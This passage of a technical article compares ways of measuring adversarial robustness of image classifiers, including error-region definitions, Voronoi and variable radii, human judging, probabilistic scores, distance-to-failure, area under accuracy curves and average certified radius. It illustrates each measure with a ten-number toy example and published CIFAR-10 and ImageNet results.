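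Testing within a small radius also misses failures beyond it, as Kim and colleagues warned. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained against Euclidean changes on 100 classes of ImageNet seemed to resist attacks that warp the image slightly. Stronger warping showed that its resistance to Euclidean changes did not carry over to these attacks.

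They also trained networks against pixel changes of increasing maximum size, and scored them against each attack on a scale where 100 means doing about as well as networks trained against that attack. When the maximum size used in training grew eightfold, the score against pixel changes rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other attacks, including warping and simulated fog and snow, fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Resistance to larger pixel changes was therefore a poor guide to resistance in general.

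The case for a small radius is that a benchmark needs a limit that everyone applies in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers limit the size of changes "to enable concrete progress". The broadest definition of an adversarial example covers any input that an attacker designs to make a classifier wrong. This definition is hard to use because someone has to supply the true label. Testing is error-prone even with a simple size limit, and a vaguer rule would leave more room for error. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together showed 18 defences to be weaker than first reported.

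A classifier that fails within a small radius also fails within every larger one, so a small radius is a sensible first test. That test is enough to compare training methods, but not to claim that a system is secure. Gilmer and colleagues themselves ask for clearly stated limits, so the dispute is about which limit to use.

### Judging the altered input by its own label

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that researchers had been using three definitions of a successful attack. The definitions differ in what they compare with the classifier's answer on the altered input. The next table shows the share of the ten numbers on which the attacker fails under each definition at radius 5.5.

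| The answer on every altered input must match | Accurate | Fragile | Reversed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the classifier's answer on the unaltered input | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| the original label (adversarial accuracy) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| the altered input's own true label | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first definition measures only whether the answer changes, so the constant predictor gets a perfect score. Under the last definition, which Diochnos and colleagues call the error-region definition, an attack succeeds only if it moves the input into the region where the classifier is wrong. The accurate classifier is never wrong, so no attack on it succeeds. The constant predictor is wrong about every number from 0 up, and at radius 5.5 the attacker can move any of the ten inputs into that range.

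All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every unaltered input and no allowed change alters the true label. At radius 0.5, the second and third definitions give the same scores for all four classifiers, because no change of that size crosses 0. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees a real mistake in every case.

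It also penalizes over-stability, so the constant predictor loses points steadily as the radius grows:

| Score against the true label at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boundary at 0.5 instead of 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Fragile classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
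| Reversed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant predictor | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The second row shows a weakness that this definition doesn't remove. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is wrong only about the numbers from 0 up to 0.5, but at radius 5.5 the attacker can move every input into that range. It then ties at 0% with the reversed classifier, which is wrong about everything. With an unlimited radius, a classifier scores 100% if it is right about every possible input and 0% otherwise.

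Diochnos and colleagues proved that the radius need not be very large for this to happen. Suppose that the inputs are strings of $n$ random bits, that distance is the number of positions where two strings differ, and that a classifier misclassifies 1% of all strings. An attacker can turn half of all strings into misclassified ones by flipping about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits, and 99% of them by flipping about $2.34\sqrt n$. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips.

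The attacker's task is hardest when the misclassified strings lie close together, for example when they are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$, so the lowest 1% begins about 2.33 standard deviations, or $1.16\sqrt n$ ones, below the average. A string with an average number of ones is therefore about $1.16\sqrt n$ flips from a misclassified string, and half of all strings are no further away. By a theorem in geometry, any other set of the same size is at least as easy to reach.

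Diochnos and colleagues' bounds are for random bits, and they say the bounds don't cover images. But their result shows that using the true label can't by itself make a score informative at every radius. Each lost point then corresponds to a real mistake within the attacker's reach, but a large radius can still reduce nearly every imperfect classifier's score to zero.

### Using a trusted classifier as the judge

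In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) define the true label as the one given by a reference classifier, which for images would be human vision. A change to an input counts against a model only if the model's label matched the reference label before the change, the reference label stays the same, and the model's label changes. Mistakes on unaltered inputs count separately as ordinary errors.

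With the true rule as the reference, only the fragile classifier has adversarial errors at radius 5.5, one for each of the ten inputs. The reversed classifier has none because it was already wrong about every input before the attack. Adversarial error alone therefore cannot distinguish the reversed classifier from the accurate one, and Suggala and colleagues combine it with the ordinary error. Subtracting both from 100% gives 100% for the accurate classifier, 0% for the fragile and reversed ones, and 50% for the constant predictor.

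The constant predictor keeps its 50% because this definition excludes every change that alters the true label. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 and a network still answers "3", Suggala and colleagues don't count an error, but Diochnos and colleagues do under their error-region definition. An over-stable network can therefore get a perfect score under the first definition and a poor one under the second. The error-region definition is the better choice for a tester who worries about over-stability.

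Suggala and colleagues proved that if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible on unaltered data, it also has the lowest combined standard and adversarial error, however the two are weighted. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Part of that conclusion follows from the definition, since the reference can't disagree with itself. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relies on thousands of weak features, and tiny changes to them reverse its answer. If that classifier were the reference, each reversal would count as a change in the true label.

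The choice of judge can therefore decide the result. Suppose a tester used the fragile classifier as the judge for the ten numbers. The fragile classifier would score 100% at every radius, because its own mistakes in the thin strips would count as correct. The accurate classifier would score 20% at radius 5.5, because for eight of the ten inputs the attacker could reach a strip on the other side of 0 where the fragile classifier wrongly gives the original label.

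Suggala and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. When the reference is imperfect, giving more weight to adversarial errors shifts the best classifier towards the reference and away from the most accurate one.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also argues that the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the usual definition of robustness, which rewards a model for keeping its output constant around each input. It proposes that the output should change as the correct answer changes. Applying this definition again requires some source for the correct answer at unlabelled inputs.

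### Letting distances set the limits

Kim and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by using the test inputs themselves. Under their rule, the attacker may move an input by at most ε, and only within its Voronoi cell, the region nearer to that input than to any other test input. These cells never overlap, so no two test inputs can conflict, however large ε becomes.

Among the ten numbers, the cell of −4 runs from −4.5 to −3.5, and the cell of −1 runs from −1.5 to 0. The cell of −5 has no lower end, so at radius 5.5 the attacker can move −5 anywhere from −10.5 to −4.5. No cell crosses 0, so the accurate classifier scores 100%. The fragile classifier scores 0% because every cell contains a strip where it is wrong. The reversed classifier also scores 0%, and the constant predictor scores 50%.

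The Voronoi score equals ordinary adversarial accuracy at any radius below half the distance between the two closest test inputs. At larger radii, the Voronoi rule prevents the attacker from turning one test input into another.

Checking the limits of one image's cell in a set of 10,000 means comparing distances with the 9,999 others, so Kim and colleagues give bounds that use only the $m$ nearest neighbours. If an altered input only has to stay closer to its original than to those neighbours, the attacker's region is at least as large as the true cell, and the score can't be too high. To get a score that can't be too low, they also restrict the attacker to less than half the distance to the next nearest neighbour. Within that distance, an altered input is always closer to its original than to any omitted image.

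Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, keep the round perturbation sets but give each input its own radius. The formula in their earlier paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), is

$$\varepsilon(x)=c\cdot\rho(x)$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label and $c$ is a constant that the tester chooses. If $c$ is at most one half, the perturbation sets of differently labelled inputs can't overlap.

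With $c=1/2$, the radius is 1 for the numbers −1 and 1, and 3 for −5 and 5. The accurate model again scores 100%, the fragile and reversed models score 0%, and the constant model scores 50%. A fixed radius large enough to test −5 and 5 at a distance of 3 would also let the attacker move −1 and 1 across 0.

A second example from Chowdhury and Urner shows that a fixed radius can give a perfect score to a boundary that passes needlessly close to a point, even when no inputs conflict. The example has four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and are 0.2 apart, so any radius above 0.1 creates a conflict. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) also have different labels but are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 scores 100% at radius 0.1, although it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9). With $c=1/2$, the radius for (1, 0.9) is 0.55, so the horizontal boundary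 fails there and scores 75%. A boundary that rises on the right can score 100%.

They also proved that, for some sets of data, a fixed radius that is even slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest known example, avoids this conflict when trained on random points from the variable perturbation sets. If the labels contain no noise, its accuracy still approaches 100% as the data grow. But the number of examples required for that guarantee includes a factor of $3^d d^{d/2}$, which is above $10^{1500}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, so the theorem doesn't show that a realistic amount of data would be enough.

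### Why distances can't replace the true label

The good results on the ten numbers depend on a convenient choice of test inputs. Because −1 and 1 are equally far from 0, the border between their cells lies on the true boundary. If we remove −1, the nearest class A input to 1 is −2, and the border moves to −0.5. The attacker may then move 1 to −0.3, whose true label is A. The accurate classifier correctly answers A but is marked wrong, so it scores 89% at radius 5.5. A classifier with its boundary at −0.5 scores 100%, although it misclassifies the numbers from −0.5 up to 0.

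Variable radii have the same problem. Without −1, the formula with $c=1/2$ gives the input 1 a radius of 1.5, and the attacker can cross 0 again. A smaller $c$ would prevent that, but it would leave more harmless changes untested around every other input. The tester can't determine the right value from the distances.

Kim and colleagues proved that, as the radius grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour rule that uses the test inputs and their labels as its known examples gets a Voronoi score of 100%. Any other classifier that scores 100% can differ from this rule only on the borders between cells. The score therefore measures agreement with the rule. They add that defences built for small radii also match the nearest-neighbour rule close to each data point, although their developers did not intend this.

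Agreement with this rule is a weak standard for photographs. A pixel-by-pixel distance compares brightness at fixed positions, so two pictures of the same cat can be far apart if the cat has moved, while pictures of a cat and a dog against similar backgrounds can be close together. The theorem also concerns only the points that define the cells, so it gives no reason to expect the rule to label new photographs well.

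Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images with different labels differ by 0.737 at the pixel where they differ most. Suppose test digits are separated at least as well, and an attacker changes a 3 by up to 0.3 per pixel so that people read it as a 5. The altered digit is within 0.3 of the original 3 and at least 0.437 from every digit that isn't a 3, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels it a 3. A classifier that labels it a 5, as people do, therefore loses a point under the Voronoi score. In the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, a program could make such changes to about a fifth of test digits.

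Variable radii would allow the same changes. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so with $c=1/2$ every digit would have a radius larger than the usual 0.3. On CIFAR-10, every training image would have a radius of at least 27/255, although some photographs already lose their original meaning at 8/255. Both methods prevent conflicts between the collected images, but most invalid changes on these test sets produce images that nobody collected.

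A distance measure that always agreed with the true labels would solve this problem, but as the last section explained, it would also yield a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues also prove the converse. Given a perfect classifier, one can build such a measure by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise.

The two problems are therefore equally hard. The theorem doesn't rule out a distance that is right most of the time, and such a distance could improve a test. But an attacker looks for the exceptions, so a distance that fails on rare images could still let many invalid changes into the test.

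### Asking people

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation radius, in which human judges, rather than a formula, decide the true label. Models must tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker may submit any image, whether or not it resembles an existing one. The attack succeeds if all the judges agree that the image clearly shows one of the two and the model confidently names the other.

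The model may also decline to answer. To stop developers from winning with a model that always declines, Brown and colleagues require every model to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. A model that always answers "bird" would fail that requirement, and any clear photograph of a bicycle would also defeat it, so a constant predictor has no advantage in the contest. The contest also excludes invalid changes, because an image on which the judges disagree can't count against a model.

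The contest's drawback is that its results are very coarse. One confident mistake defeats a model, and the main prize goes to the first model to survive for 90 days. Two defeated models tie, even if one makes a confident mistake on a handful of images and the other on half of them. Survival also depends on how hard the attackers try. The contest is therefore better for testing whether a model is safe to rely on than for comparing two imperfect models.

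Human judgement is also slow. Brown and colleagues planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team because people had to check them. A 100-step attack on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 produces a million altered images, so people can check the final image of each search but can't guide every step.

Kang and colleagues instead set the largest radius for each kind of attack by increasing the size of the changes until either the altered images confuse people or a network trained against that attack falls below 25% accuracy. On the ten numbers, a limit set by confusion alone would be radius 1, where the first inputs change their true label. Just below that radius, the accurate classifier scores 100% and the fragile one 0%, but larger changes to the outermost inputs, of up to almost 5, remain untested.

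This limit is still the same for all images, although people's reactions help to set it. Some images become confusing well before others, so the limit must either allow some invalid changes or exclude many valid ones. The 25% rule also makes the limit depend on current training methods, so a weak method can stop the test at a size that people would still find easy. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) have since added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark, so it covers more kinds of change.

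A third way to use people is to run an ordinary attack and have them discard the altered images that no longer fit their labels. When Bartoldson and colleagues did this in their CIFAR-10 study, their best network's score rose by almost six points. The new score is probably too high, because the attack stopped once it had fooled the network. For each discarded image, it may have missed another version within the same radius that also fools the network but still shows the original object.

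The fragile classifier shows how large this error can be. At radius 5.5, an attack on −5 might stop at 0.3, where the classifier answers B. A judge would discard that result, because B is the true label of 0.3. The tester would have no evidence of a mistake, even though the classifier is wrong just above −4.9, about 0.1 from the original input. If this happened for all ten inputs, the tester would discard every result for a classifier that should score 0%.

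Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only valid images. To do that, an attack program needs to recognize invalid images automatically during its search. A second network could check validity, but an attacker can then look for images that fool both networks. In the Bartoldson study, GPT-4 was less reliable than people at judging validity, even though the attack had not targeted it.

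## Do averages, distances or comparisons with the best possible score help?

Several proposed scores keep the original label and every allowed change but count failures differently, so they don't need a judge to label altered inputs. Averaging over random changes separates the accurate classifier from the reversed one even at radius 5.5, but barely separates it from the fragile one. The average distance to the nearest failure separates the accurate classifier from the fragile one, but it is infinite for a constant predictor. Subtracting the best achievable score from every classifier's score does not change their ranking.

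### Averaging over random changes

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) scores a classifier by the probability that it gives the original label after a random change to a random test input, rather than a change chosen by an attacker. Suppose every change of up to 5.5 is equally likely in the ten-number example. The input 5 then lands somewhere from −0.5 to 10.5, and the accurate classifier gives the original label, B, on 95% of that range. The input 1 lands somewhere from −4.5 to 6.5, and the classifier gives B on 59% of that range.

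| Score at radius 5.5 | Accurate | Fragile | Reversed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random changes | 77.27% | 77.25% | 22.73% | 50% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The accurate classifier now beats the constant predictor by 27 points. At radius 5 and above, its average is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3}{2\varepsilon}$, so its lead shrinks as the radius grows but never disappears.

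That lead depends on the classes being the same size. If the test set contained all five numbers from class A but only the number 1 from class B, the constant predictor would score 83% at radius 5.5 and the accurate classifier 74%. Random changes also move inputs across 0, and the score still treats the original label as correct.

The fragile classifier's strips lower its average by less than 0.03 points because they fill so little of each range. Even at radius 0.5, where the two classifiers' adversarial accuracies are 100 points apart, their averages differ by only 0.1 points.

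Whether an average is useful depends on where the changes come from. Wang and colleagues describe a network that diagnoses diseases from scans, to which imperfect equipment adds random noise. A network that resists every change on 80% of scans, but often fails under noise on the other 20%, could misdiagnose many patients. They would prefer one that is right under 95% of random changes overall, even if it fully resists attack on fewer scans. The same average would be much less useful for a spam filter, because people search for its failures. Wang and colleagues present their score as a complement to adversarial accuracy, not a replacement.

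They compare each answer with the original label because an earlier score, which counted changes in the classifier's own answer, favoured constant predictors.

### Between the average and the worst case

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) asks for resistance to most changes instead of all of them. An input counts as a success if the classifier gives the input's original label on at least a share $1-\rho$ of the allowed changes, for a ρ chosen by the tester. With ρ = 0.1 and radius 5.5, the accurate classifier succeeds only on −5 and 5, so it scores 20%, against 50% for the constant predictor. It overtakes the constant predictor only when ρ reaches about 0.23. When ρ is small, the score therefore has the same problem as adversarial accuracy. But at radius 0.5, the fragile classifier's strips don't affect the score if ρ is 0.001 or more.

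On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network that Robey and colleagues trained for this goal resisted at least 99% of random changes on 88.55% of test images, but its adversarial accuracy was 0.71%. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 82.32% and 47.07% on the same two measures.

Robey and colleagues proved a result about two round, bell-shaped clouds that helps to explain how the two scores can differ so much. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best clean accuracy and the best score of this kind shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. An attacker can move an input the full distance ε towards the other class, but a random change of length ε typically moves it only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ that way, which is ε/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This is because, in many dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to any given direction.

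Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a sliding scale instead of a threshold. For each input they compute

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

where δ is a random allowed change and $L$ is the loss on the altered input. With $q=1$ this is the average loss. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the changes with the highest loss, and as $q$ grows without limit the result approaches the worst case.

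If we set the loss to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the ten numbers at radius 5.5 give these average losses, where lower is better:

| $q$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Constant predictor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The constant predictor already scores best at $q=3$. At radius 0.5, though, a larger $q$ is useful because the fragile classifier's loss rises from 0.001 at $q=1$ to 0.50 at $q=10$, while the accurate classifier's stays at 0. The scale helps find rare failures at radii where all the failures are real mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish real mistakes from correct answers that the formula counts as wrong.

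Rice and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss of CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.03:

| Network | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Trained against attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network is better on average and worse from $q=10$ upward. The values for large $q$ are hard to measure because rare changes with a high loss dominate them. Plain random sampling gave the ordinary network a loss of only 1.216 at $q=1000$. Rice and colleagues got the figure of 4.991 with a random walk that spends more time where the loss is high.

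### Counting the harmful changes

Olivier and Raj replace the all-or-nothing rule with a score called adversarial sparsity, which measures how large a random part of the perturbation set must be before it contains a harmful change. When the limit is on Euclidean distance, they pick a random direction and find the smallest angle away from it at which an attack succeeds. When the limit is on each pixel, they start from a random pattern that moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, let the attacker reverse the change on some randomly chosen pixels, and record how many the attacker needs.

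There are $2^n$ such patterns for an image of $n$ numbers. If $k$ harmful ones lie scattered at random among them, the expected sparsity varies roughly like

$$n-\log_2 k$$

The score is therefore logarithmic. Removing 99% of the harmful patterns divides $k$ by 100 and raises sparsity by about 6.6, on a scale that runs to 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. To make a large difference, a defence must repeat a reduction of this size many times, each time removing nearly all the harmful patterns that remain.

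With this measure, Olivier and Raj found that many gains on robustness benchmarks came from removing a few remaining harmful changes around images that were already almost safe. They also found that varying the training images, for instance by cropping them, made harmful changes rarer even without training against attacks, an improvement that adversarial accuracy didn't show.

Sparsity also counts changes in the classifier's own answer, so a constant predictor has no harmful changes, and the reversed classifier has the same number as the accurate one. The score therefore can't identify accurate classifiers, though it can add detail about those a tester already knows to be accurate.

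### What recent comparisons find

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven image collections in *PRBench*. They concluded that training against attacks usually protects better against random changes than methods designed for random changes, and suggested that developers may have little practical need for those methods.

The conclusion depends on which images are included in the average. *PRBench* averages only over images that a network labels correctly before any perturbation. A constant predictor would score 100%, because it never changes its answer on the one class it gets right. We can approximate the average over all images by multiplying each published figure by the network's clean accuracy. The table gives these estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, at perturbation sizes of 0.03 and 0.12 (about 31/255).

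| | Ordinary | Trained on random noise | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 94.17% | 83.83% |
| After AutoAttack | 0% | 0% | 46.34% |
| Random changes of 0.03, correct images only | 97.64% | 99.12% | 99.63% |
| Random changes of 0.03, all images | 93% | 93% | 84% |
| Random changes of 0.12, correct images only | 47.07% | 70.48% | 94.85% |
| Random changes of 0.12, all images | 45% | 66% | 80% |

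At a radius of 0.03, the network trained against attacks ranks first if the average includes only correctly classified images, but last if it includes all images. At 0.12 it ranks first either way, by a wide margin. For these networks, a larger radius makes the average more informative. Adversarial accuracy becomes less informative at about this radius, where the networks of Shaeiri and colleagues ranked in the reverse order of their clean accuracy.

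Images the classifier mislabels were left out because keeping a wrong answer isn't a useful kind of robustness. That is a good reason to exclude them from a score based on the classifier's own answers. But a score based on the original labels already counts them as failures, so excluding them only removes the penalty for inaccuracy.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train directly for the probability of resisting random changes. They prove a lower bound on that probability in terms of how different two distributions are, one concentrated near the original image and the other on images where the network's loss is high. The terms of the bound combine into something simpler:

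$$\text{probability of resisting a random change}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{average loss under random changes}}{\text{smallest loss on any error}}$$

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. When a network gives a wrong label, it assigns the right one a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 over random changes therefore means that at most about 10% of them cause an error.

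The paper's method generates several altered versions of each image and weights each version by $e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is its loss and $c$ is a positive constant. With $c=1$, a version with loss 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with loss 3. Ordinary training against attacks, by contrast, concentrates on the highest loss. The paper reports consistent gains in resistance to random changes, and also reports gains from adding the weights to an existing method of training against attacks.

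### Distance to the nearest failure

A tester can avoid choosing a radius by measuring how far each input must move before the classifier fails. Carlini and colleagues list the average or median of these distances as a common definition of robustness. They recommend reporting the size of the changes instead of the success rate for attacks with no size limit, because these attacks should succeed on nearly every input.

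On the ten numbers, the mean distance is 3 for the accurate classifier, 0.1 for the fragile one and 0 for the reversed one. This ranking is sensible and doesn't require choosing a radius. But the constant predictor never fails on class A, however far those inputs move, so its mean distance is infinite.

A non-constant classifier can also increase its mean distance while becoming less accurate. If we move the boundary from 0 to 0.5, five inputs gain 0.5 and five lose 0.5, so the mean stays at 3. A boundary at 2.5 mislabels the inputs 1 and 2, whose distances can't fall below 0, while every class A input gains 2.5. The mean rises to 3.2, while clean accuracy falls to 80%. The mean keeps rising as the boundary moves further right.

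The median distance is safer when no class makes up half of the test set. A constant predictor is wrong about 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so its median distance is 0. But a model that always answers "healthy" has an infinite median distance on a test set of 95 healthy scans and 5 diseased ones.

*ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) reports the half-distortion, the distance at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. They designed it to measure robustness independently of accuracy, which they report alongside it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary network had 80.5% accuracy and a half-distortion of 0.15 brightness steps, on a scale of 0 to 255. A network of the same design trained against attacks had 60.8% accuracy and a half-distortion of 2.56 steps.

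The half-distortion's separation from accuracy is also its weakness, because it can rank a less accurate classifier higher. A constant predictor never loses half of its correct answers, so its half-distortion is infinite and it ranks first. The classifier with its boundary at 2.5 gets 3.5, compared with 3 for the accurate one. A reader who also sees the accuracy can reject the constant predictor.

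### The area under the accuracy curve

The area under the curve of adversarial accuracy against radius combines the results at many radii. Each input counts as correct at every radius below its distance to the nearest failure and as incorrect at every radius above it. The total area is therefore the mean of these distances. If the curve stops at some radius $E$, the area is still a mean, but any distance above $E$ counts as $E$.

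The cap makes the constant predictor's score finite. On the ten numbers, the constant predictor's area is $E/2$, while the accurate classifier's is 3 for any $E$ of at least 5, so the constant predictor scores higher once $E$ exceeds 6. The tester therefore still has to choose a radius, although a poor choice matters less than it does for adversarial accuracy, where the constant predictor scores higher at any radius above 3.

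Subtracting the level of random guessing removes this advantage if the classes are equal. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, describe an existing score of this kind, ARA, which measures the area between the curve and the chance level. They propose going further and counting the area only while accuracy stays above the level at which the classifier is useful. For $C$ classes, their default for that level is

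$$\tau=\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)}$$

which is 75% for two classes and 25% for ten.

| Score on the ten numbers | Accurate | Boundary at 2.5 | Fragile | Reversed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area up to radius 10 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Area above 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Area while accuracy is at least 75% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

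Both corrections rank the accurate classifier first and the constant predictor last. They work because they exclude large radii, where more and more of the accurate classifier's correct answers count as errors.

The CIFAR-10 networks of Shaeiri and colleagues show the effect on real data. Their published scores cover radii of 0, 8, 16 and 32 steps of 1/255. Drawing straight lines between those points gives these areas, also in steps of 1/255:

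| Final training radius | Area up to 32/255 | Area above 10% | Area while accuracy is at least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 16/255 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| 32/255 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Constant predictor | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The network trained at 16/255 ranks first and the constant predictor last in every column, whereas the constant predictor ranked above the network trained at 8/255 on adversarial accuracy at 32/255 alone. Without a correction, the constant predictor's area would keep growing and overtake the 8/255 network's at a radius of a little over 100/255.

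The threshold also changes which training method looks best. McCoppin and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 70% accuracy, a CIFAR-10 network trained at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 beat networks trained at larger radii. The other networks gained accuracy mainly at radii where they were already below 70%, and they lost accuracy at smaller radii.

Both corrections can mislead when the classes are unequal in size and the tester takes chance to be $1/C$. A model that always answers "healthy" on the 95 healthy and 5 diseased scans scores 95% at every radius, far above both 50% and 75%, so its area grows without limit. Using the largest class's share as the chance level solves this, but the scores still don't show which changes are invalid.

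### How a constant predictor gets any average certified radius

Researchers who work on certificates have used a similar average, and Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a constant predictor can make it as large as it likes. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. It adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p$ under the noise, with $p$ above one half, no change smaller than

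$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the function Φ that gave the scores for two bell curves. The average certified radius is the mean of $R$ over the test set, with 0 for every input that the smoothed classifier mislabels.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the tester estimates it from $N$ noisy copies and uses a value that exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most α. If all $N$ copies get the same answer, the tester can use $\alpha^{1/N}$, because any smaller $p$ would produce that result with probability $p^N < \alpha$. The certified radius is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$.

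A constant predictor always gets $N$ identical answers. If there are $K$ classes and it names the most common one, it is right about at least $1/K$ of the test set, so

$$\text{average certified radius}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big)$$

As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. To exceed a target $M$, it is enough to choose

$$N>\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln\Phi(MK/\sigma)}$$

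(The published proof prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

The growth is very slow. With two classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, reaching an average of 3 takes about seven billion noisy copies of each input. Researchers usually use 100,000, which limits any single radius to about 3.8σ. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, a constant predictor would then average 0.38, well below the 0.53 of the weakest trained network Sun and colleagues list. Increasing σ also raises its score, because noise doesn't change its answers and its certified radius therefore grows in proportion to σ. At σ = 3 it would average 1.14, above every trained network in their comparison, all of which used σ of 1 or less.

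The number of copies can also reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues compare a constant predictor on two equal classes with a classifier that gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every input:

| Noisy copies per input | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 0.565 | 0.750 | 0.913 |
| Right on 90% of copies of every input | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant predictor always scores higher because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another.

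Developers have benefited from this weakness, whether or not they meant to. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, and found that seven claimed the best results based on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. To show how easily this average can be raised, they trained a network that discards hard images partway through training and concentrates on easy ones. With σ = 1, it kept only 58% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Its average certified radius was 0.844, above the previous record of 0.815, but it labelled only 42.0% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 51.5% for plain training on noisy images.

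As a replacement, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, using whichever σ works best there, if all testers use the same number of copies and the same α. If the settings vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of $p$, the probability of the right label, measured with many copies. A reader can then work out certified accuracy for other settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires $p$ of at least 0.81. For the network that discarded hard images, 31.6% of test images meet this requirement.

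Under the distribution, one network is better than another only if, for every value of $p$ from one half to 1, a larger share of its inputs exceeds $p$. Many pairs then have no winner, which is less misleading than a ranking that depends on the number of copies. However, a constant predictor doesn't necessarily come last. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at every radius, while that of the plain noise-trained network with σ = 1 falls from 51.5% to 9.2% at radius 1.75 and 2.3% at 2.5. Publishing the full curve doesn't prevent this crossing, but it lets readers see it and the low start.

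### Subtracting the best achievable score

No classifier can score above 50% on the ten numbers at radius 5.5, so a tester might report how far each classifier falls short of 50%. The accurate classifier would fall short by 50 points and the constant predictor by none. Comparing every score with the same maximum, whether by subtraction or division, can't change the classifiers' ranking. The comparison is still useful for judging a single classifier, because it shows how much its score could improve.

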